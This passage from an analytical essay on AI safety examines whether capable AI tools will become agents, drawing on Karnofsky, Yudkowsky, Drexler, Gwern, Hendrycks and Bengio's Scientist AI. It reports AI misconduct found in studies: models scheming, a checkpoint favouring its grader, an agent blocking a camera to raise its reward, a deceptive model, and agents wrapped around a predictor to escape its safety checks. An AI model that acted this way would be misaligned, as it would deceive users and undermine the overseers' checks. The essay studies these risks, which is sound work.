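Suppose an agent runs every 30 minutes and acts on its goal correctly in 99% of sessions. If each mistake carried over to all later sessions, the agent would have only a 62% chance of still having the right goal after a day (0.99⁴⁸). If it reread unchanged instructions every session, mistakes would not carry over, and it would still be right 99% of the time. Files can therefore stabilise a goal or spread a mistake, depending on whether the agent reads the owner's original instructions or its own account of them.

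The results on drift are consistent with this. The instruction to maximise profit remained visible throughout, but some models gave more weight to the record of what the fund had been doing. GPT-5.1 kept returning to the instruction even when the record was misleading, so the objection doesn't apply equally to all models. Memory does much less to reduce sensitivity to small changes. Gemini's scheming fell from 59% to 7% when it lost one tool, and it isn't obvious that better notes would have prevented the drop.

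Whether a model with instructions, memory and tools counts as one lasting agent matters for questions such as who is responsible for a promise, but it matters less for safety. If the model works toward the same outcome in session after session, the effects accumulate whether or not the sessions count as one agent.

### What the scaffold creates and what it reveals

A scaffold creates much of what makes a system an agent. It can supply the target, the feedback, the means of acting and the occasion to act, and its owner can change any of these without changing the model's weights. In the OpenLife project, unrequested activity rose steeply after the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions. If we define an agent as a model with tools, as Anthropic does, a scaffold can turn a model into an agent.

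How well the system pursues its target depends much more on training. Given the same instruction and the same record, GPT-5.1 returned to profit and Qwen3-235B moved further away from it. The loop lets a model try again after a failure, but the model has to recognise the failure and think of something else to try.

Aims that nobody assigned are harder to attribute to either training or what was added afterwards. The late o3 checkpoint tended to side with its grader on tasks that didn't include an instruction to do so, and the difference from the early checkpoint came from training. Gemini schemed in 3% of runs without encouragement, so the encouraging passages may have revealed a tendency left by training. But they may also have given the model a role to play, which is at least as plausible given the large effect of removing one tool.

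Researchers could separate these influences by swapping agents' notes. They could start with two copies of one network, A trained on long tasks with outcome reward and B trained only on examples of good answers. The two copies should do equally well on short errands. Each would run as an agent for a month with the same tools, timer and starting instructions, and keep its own notes. The researchers would then test each copy with each set of notes. In the test, the user would say that an employer now pays the internet bill, and the researchers would count how often the agent kept trying to lower it. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

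| | A's notes | B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 35% |
| Model B | 10% | 5% |

Here, changing the model shifts the rate by 30 percentage points and changing the notes shifts it by 5, so the unwanted persistence would come mainly from training. If the rate were instead 40% for A with its own notes and 5% in the other three cases, the higher rate would require both the model and the notes.

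Training also affects what each model writes in its notes, so an effect of the notes could still come from training. The researchers would therefore need a third set of notes, written by people, that recorded the same events without either model's interpretation. They should also repeat the test with different starting instructions. An aim that appeared under all of them would be more likely to come from training than one that changed with the wording.

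Menon and colleagues similarly gave GPT-4o-mini's record to other models. Qwen3-235B's behaviour followed the record, while GPT-5.1's followed the instructions. But these models came from different companies and differed in size, data and ability, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their training made the difference.

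## Will capable tools be replaced by agents?

Developers can turn a model into an agent by adding instructions, memory and tools, but they could also leave those parts out. AI researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about whether very capable systems will remain tools, and they often conflate three claims: that capable tools are possible, that they can compete with agents, so people will keep building and buying them, and that a tool will stay a tool once people rely on it. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false. For example, a company could build an excellent route planner that only displays routes, lose its customers to a rival whose planner also drives the car, and then make its own planner drive too.

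### Karnofsky's default picture

Karnofsky's argument was mainly about what is possible. In the part of his 2012 essay reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he claimed that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because nearly all the software he knew of worked as a tool or could easily do so. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions as separate steps before carrying any of them out, which would let programmers leave out the last step.

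Some people told Karnofsky that advanced AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up as a better tool. Others expected programmers to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that programmers in that much of a hurry would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a significant concession, because competition might still favor agents over tools.

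Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky had considered only the software that people notice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, as do factory robots and high-frequency trading programs when they act. Yudkowsky thought programmers include a person when human advice is worth the trouble of getting it, which more often than not it isn't.

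Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan is simple. A chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may be unable to check whether a new protein will fold as an AI predicts. The tool therefore has to select an explanation, and its designers have to decide what makes one better than another. If it selects whatever leads the user to the best outcome, a persuasive falsehood may score well. Selecting whatever makes the user's expectations most accurate may favour advice that leaves the user with an easily predicted future. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might still be the best design, but he thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

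Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested a way to remove one incentive to manipulate users. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to a user who follows it, and half of users would. Plan B is worth only 7, but its pitch is so appealing that 90% would follow it. If developers score advice by its average result, A gets 5 and B gets 6.3, so the system learns to make appealing pitches. If they score it by the result for a user who does follow it, A gets 10 and B gets 7, and the pitch makes no difference. Drexler warned that competition could still favour appealing messages. His method also doesn't help users with advice they can't check.

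### A plan that includes the planner

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at strategy than anyone on the staff. For many goals, the best plan would then be to let the AI pursue the goal directly. This needn't be explicit in the plan. The conversion could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so closely, that they only carry out its decisions.

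How far this applies depends on which options the tool searches. If a courier firm asks a route planner for the fastest route, it gets a list of streets, because the planner considers only streets. If the firm asks a general model how to deliver more parcels next year, connecting the model to the vans is a possible answer and may well be a good one. In the comments, a reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent with a lasting goal. Armstrong answered that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be to turn it into an agent. He accepted that the real question was how well his simplified case would apply to real systems.

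If agents perform better than tools, a tool that gives good advice will recommend using an agent, and a user who takes that advice will switch. This can happen without the tool wanting anything. Whether tools stay tools therefore depends partly on whether agents do perform better.

### What human review costs

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks they do, for two reasons. The economic one, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, starts from Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast,

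speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI system takes a minute to choose a trade and a person takes another minute to approve it. Here p is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because the person would still take a minute.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. If the AI's step and the person's approval each take a minute, removing the approval would double the speed. If the AI's step falls to 6 seconds, removing the approval would cut the total from 66 seconds to 6, making the process 11 times as fast.

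A person can also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Gwern adds that people who rarely need to correct a machine lose the skill to do it.

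This argument is strongest where decisions are quick and frequent. If a model spends 72 hours on an engineering design and an engineer then reviews it for three, removing the review saves only 4% of the time. Having the engineer approve each of the model's thousands of steps would add far more time. For long tasks, the economic pressure is therefore mainly to let a system act freely during the work, not to remove the final review. OpenAI's Dots, for example, monitor prices on their own but need the user's approval to buy.

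Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Drexler was more optimistic, because people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every cycle. That preserves some human control, but a person who only monitors may not notice a mistake until the system has made it.

### Does acting improve learning?

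Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better when it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C at which an alloy fails. Testing temperatures at random would take something like a thousand tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range would take about ten, because each test halves the range. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind for active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples people label.

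Other choices happen inside a network. Attention mechanisms select which parts of an input to process most, and some networks spend more computation on harder problems. A learner can also choose settings for its own training, such as how much to change its weights at each step.

A learner's choice of actions matters most when useful experience is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains very little about gripping. A learner that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can make progress. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

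These examples show that choosing helps a system learn, but many of the choices have little to do with the kind of agency that matters for safety. The rule of testing the middle of the range picks each experiment for the information it will give the laboratory, but the rule is a few lines of code and pursues no other goal. Attention affects only the network's own calculation.

A system can also stop choosing its own actions once training ends. After playing millions of games against itself, a Go program can display the move it rates highest and let a person decide whether to play it. Karnofsky's idea of improving a tool for a fixed number of rounds is similar. Gwern's examples are therefore better evidence that the best training involves acting than that the best product must be an agent. The risk is that a system trained as an agent keeps the aims it acquired after developers turn it back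 into a tool. The reward-seeking of the late o3 checkpoint suggests this might happen.

A product that can act has an advantage when it has to gather information during a task. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message will usually beat a model that has to guess the message. A person could run the program and paste the message back, but that would add the delays Gwern describes in his economic argument.

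### The proof that agents include tools

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it then works as a tool. Everything a tool can do is therefore something an agent can do, so

best result of any agent ≥ best result of any tool

The inequality is correct, since adding options can't lower a maximum. Gwern adds two conditions for applying it in practice. The agent must have enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help. Where acting does help, its horizon must be long enough for the gains to exceed the losses from exploring. He also allows that the two sides might be equal in intelligence.

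These conditions can change which system is better. Suppose acting improves the result of each task by 0.1 points, but an agent loses 50 points in failed attempts while it learns to act. It needs 500 tasks to recover that loss, so a company with 200 tasks would do better with the tool. The proof also compares the best possible systems, but a company gets whichever system its training finds, and a larger set of options takes longer to search.

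A bigger problem is that "best" depends on the measure. If the measure leaves out something the user cares about, the agent's extra options include harmful ways to score well. In the MONA experiments, the agent that could learn from later rewards blocked a camera and earned more reward than the agent that did what its designers wanted. The inequality held for the reward, but the higher-scoring agent served its designers' purpose less well. The proof therefore shows that agents can outscore tools on any fixed measure, but not that buyers would be happy with the result.

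### Many services or one large predictor

Drexler expected general AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and programming, and rejected the assumption that it must be a single agent. One of the services would be developing new services. Some would be agents with limited jobs, but none would need all the abilities of the collection. He thought that combining those abilities in one autonomous agent would make the system harder to build and to align with human goals, without providing any service that the collection could not.

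Self-driving cars show the advantage of organising AI in this way. Each car is an agent on the road, but it doesn't have to learn by itself. A company that pools data from 10,000 cars gathers experience 10,000 times as fast as one car could, and it spreads the cost of training over all of them. It can also test an improvement before any car uses it.

Drexler didn't think this arrangement would make AI safe. He warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent nobody had designed, and that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents on purpose. He thought systems that pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be an especially difficult problem.

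In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak also separated intelligence from goals. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims. Barak argued that a pretrained model can likewise add intelligence to an agent, either a person or another AI system. He estimated that next-word prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation in training models like GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" then turned the result into a chatbot. He thought prediction would continue to account for most of the computation, because a model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

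Training practice in 2025 and 2026 supports part of this. Developers still begin with pretraining, which gives far more frequent feedback than outcome reward. A network gets about 50,000 predictions to learn from in a 50,000-word document, while an agent that writes as many words repairing a program may get a single score. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains come increasingly from training after pretraining, so the adapter probably contributes more than it did when Barak wrote.

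The share of computation is a poor guide to goal-directedness because a small part of a system can direct the rest, as a driver directs a much heavier forklift. Similarly, Anthropic eliminated one kind of misbehaviour on a test by training a model on a small set of chats. Barak accepted that developers can build agents on top of predictors, and his comparison gives no reason to expect those agents to be weakly goal-directed.

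Drexler's picture of many separate services describes today's AI products better than the networks behind them. Companies sell such services, but one set of weights can serve as a translator, a tutor and a coding agent, given different instructions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems, and that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought. Shared weights also weaken the safety case for limited services. If training gives a model a tendency to do whatever its grader rates highly, every service that uses the model may have the same tendency. Such a fault would be easier to contain if the services ran on separate networks.

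### When competition acts as selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms. For this to happen, the systems must vary, later systems must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three conditions. Google Chrome added features that attracted users, while Internet Explorer came to seem slow and insecure. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favor of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Although browsers don't reproduce, Chrome's design spread to a competitor.

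In a scenario that Hendrycks calls speculative, competition leads companies to give AI systems more authority. A company carefully checks the advertisements its AI writes, finds nothing to correct for a year and stops checking. It then replaces its detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign, and perhaps gives the AI access to a bank account. Companies that refuse fall behind. Competition also favours agents with weaker restrictions. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" will generally outperform one with the rule "don't break the law" because it has more options.

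Companies want people to use agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) notes that Sam Altman predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year, and that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to them. It also argues that systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Experiments on long tasks support the claim that this training makes systems more persistent within a task, but they provide much weaker evidence that it gives them aims that outlast the task.

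Usage figures are consistent with the companies' plans. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users let it act without approval more often than newer users did, and its longest stretches of uninterrupted work got longer. But Claude Code was already an agent, so these figures don't measure how many people have replaced a tool with one.

Wider use of agents also doesn't mean that the systems have acquired goals of their own. If a firm replaces a chatbot with a coding agent that runs on the same model, the model's weights don't change. For competition to produce new goals, models must differ in what they pursue, this difference must affect which models spread, and developers must pass it on to later models, deliberately or not.

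Suppose a company offers two equally useful versions of a personal agent, and one of them keeps its notes in a format that no other product can read. That version loses 5% of its users each month, while the other loses 10%. If it starts with a tenth of the users and nobody new joins, it will have about 29% of those who remain after two years. But the company's next model might not have the same habit unless the developers pass it on, for example by training the model on the old version's records or rewarding it for keeping users.

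Even if the habit were passed from model to model, keeping users might be only its function and not the agent's goal. It would be a goal if the agent found other ways to keep its users after the company made the notes readable. Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. By that standard, a spreadsheet program that replaced clerks was arguably selfish too, so the term can't distinguish an agent from a tool.

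Competition can also work against harmful aims. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users, and customers may abandon an agent they catch lying. But Hendrycks points out that a product can spread just by appearing useful. Buyers and developers can select against deception only when they detect it.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a capable system that would have no goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), each a matter of degree. They think dangerous agency requires all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but only estimate probabilities.

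It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and gives each theory T a weight according to Bayes' rule:

P(T | data) ∝ P(T) × P(data | T)

A theory gets more weight if it is simple, which raises P(T), and if it makes the observed data likely. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over theories of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

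*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, while a system of this kind, called the Predictor, forecasts the consequences. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.9 gives a 1% chance that the patch will cause a serious failure, and a theory with a weight of 0.1 gives a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, so a safety check that blocks any action with a risk above 2% would stop the patch. If the system used only the most likely theory, it would forecast a 1% risk, and the check would allow the patch.

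Bengio and colleagues want training to prevent goals from emerging. A language model can usually answer a request in many acceptable ways, so a hidden aim could influence which answer it gives. Scientist AI's training objective gives each question exactly one correct probability, so any bias toward a preferred outcome counts as an error. Training also ignores what happens in the world after the system answers, an approach *AI Safety* calls consequence-invariant training. Unlike the recommenders that Krueger and colleagues studied, the Predictor should not benefit from changing its audience. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next that could sustain a long plan.

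The training data separate what people say from what is true. If a minister writes that a bridge is safe, the system learns that the minister wrote this, and has to infer whether the bridge is safe. Ordinary pretraining instead rewards a network for predicting what the minister would write next. *AI Safety* suggests that this imitation may explain some misbehaviour that serves none of the user's goals, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

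A forecast can still influence what it predicts. Suppose bank customers stay calm if the system forecasts a 10% chance of a bank run but panic if it forecasts 90%, so that the real chance matches the forecast either way. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system with an aim could choose the one that served that aim. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

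*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes how a later version of the design handles this. The Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, so it has a single answer for what would follow each announcement. A separate program selects what to release, using rules that people have written in advance and can audit. The choice between calm and panic still has to be made, but it is now made outside the trained network.

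### Whether the Predictor would work, and what a loop adds

The guarantee of a single correct answer applies fully only to a perfectly trained system. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping a mountain range with very poor sight and an altimeter, which gives the height of each place visited, but the searcher may never reach the highest peak. The system could miss a theory that predicts a disaster, and so report a low risk too confidently. Bengio and colleagues propose giving it all existing scientific theories to start from and using stricter safety thresholds where its estimates are uncertain. They also expect more computing power to bring the estimates closer to the correct ones.

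Their follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes more than a chosen amount of harm. To do serious harm despite safety checks, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare in networks before training. It also relies on training never directly rewarding them, and on other assumptions about how training proceeds. The result is progress on the theory, but it doesn't show that a large Predictor would be as useful as the language models companies already sell.

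Scientist AI might not have to compete with agents directly, because a company could use it to check an agent's proposed actions. But Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent. Developers would then have to pay for a second very capable system, and its checks would add some delay. Scientist AI could also help with research by identifying the most informative experiments for people to run. This would provide some of the benefits that Gwern attributes to agents, though only as fast as people could run the experiments.

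The most obvious objection is that a user can turn the Predictor into an agent with a simple loop. A program could list 20 possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to raise a company's profits, carry out the best one, add the results to the next question and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do something like this, even by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise says that its guarantees cover only agency that arises within the Predictor, and that people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent.

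Unlike an agent trained with outcome reward, an agent built this way would have its goal written in a line of code, and changing that line from profit to customer satisfaction would change what the whole system pursued. If the Predictor worked as intended, it would have no aim of its own that could bias the probabilities. But the agent could still take harmful instrumental actions. If hiding a fault from customers was likely to raise profits, the agent would hide it unless a safety check blocked the action.

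A loop also makes small errors in the safety check more dangerous. Suppose the loop evaluates 10,000 actions, 500 of them are harmful, and the check wrongly passes 1% of the harmful ones. Five harmful actions remain available, and if one of them has the highest expected profit, the loop will choose it, however rare such errors are.

Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of Scientist AI to refuse questions and answers that carry too much risk. This works only when people use the system through software that includes the check. Anyone who obtained the weights could write the loop without it. The researchers therefore say that technical measures won't be enough without laws, regulation and international treaties. Karnofsky similarly answered the argument about a race for power by calling for security against the people who would launch unsafe agents.
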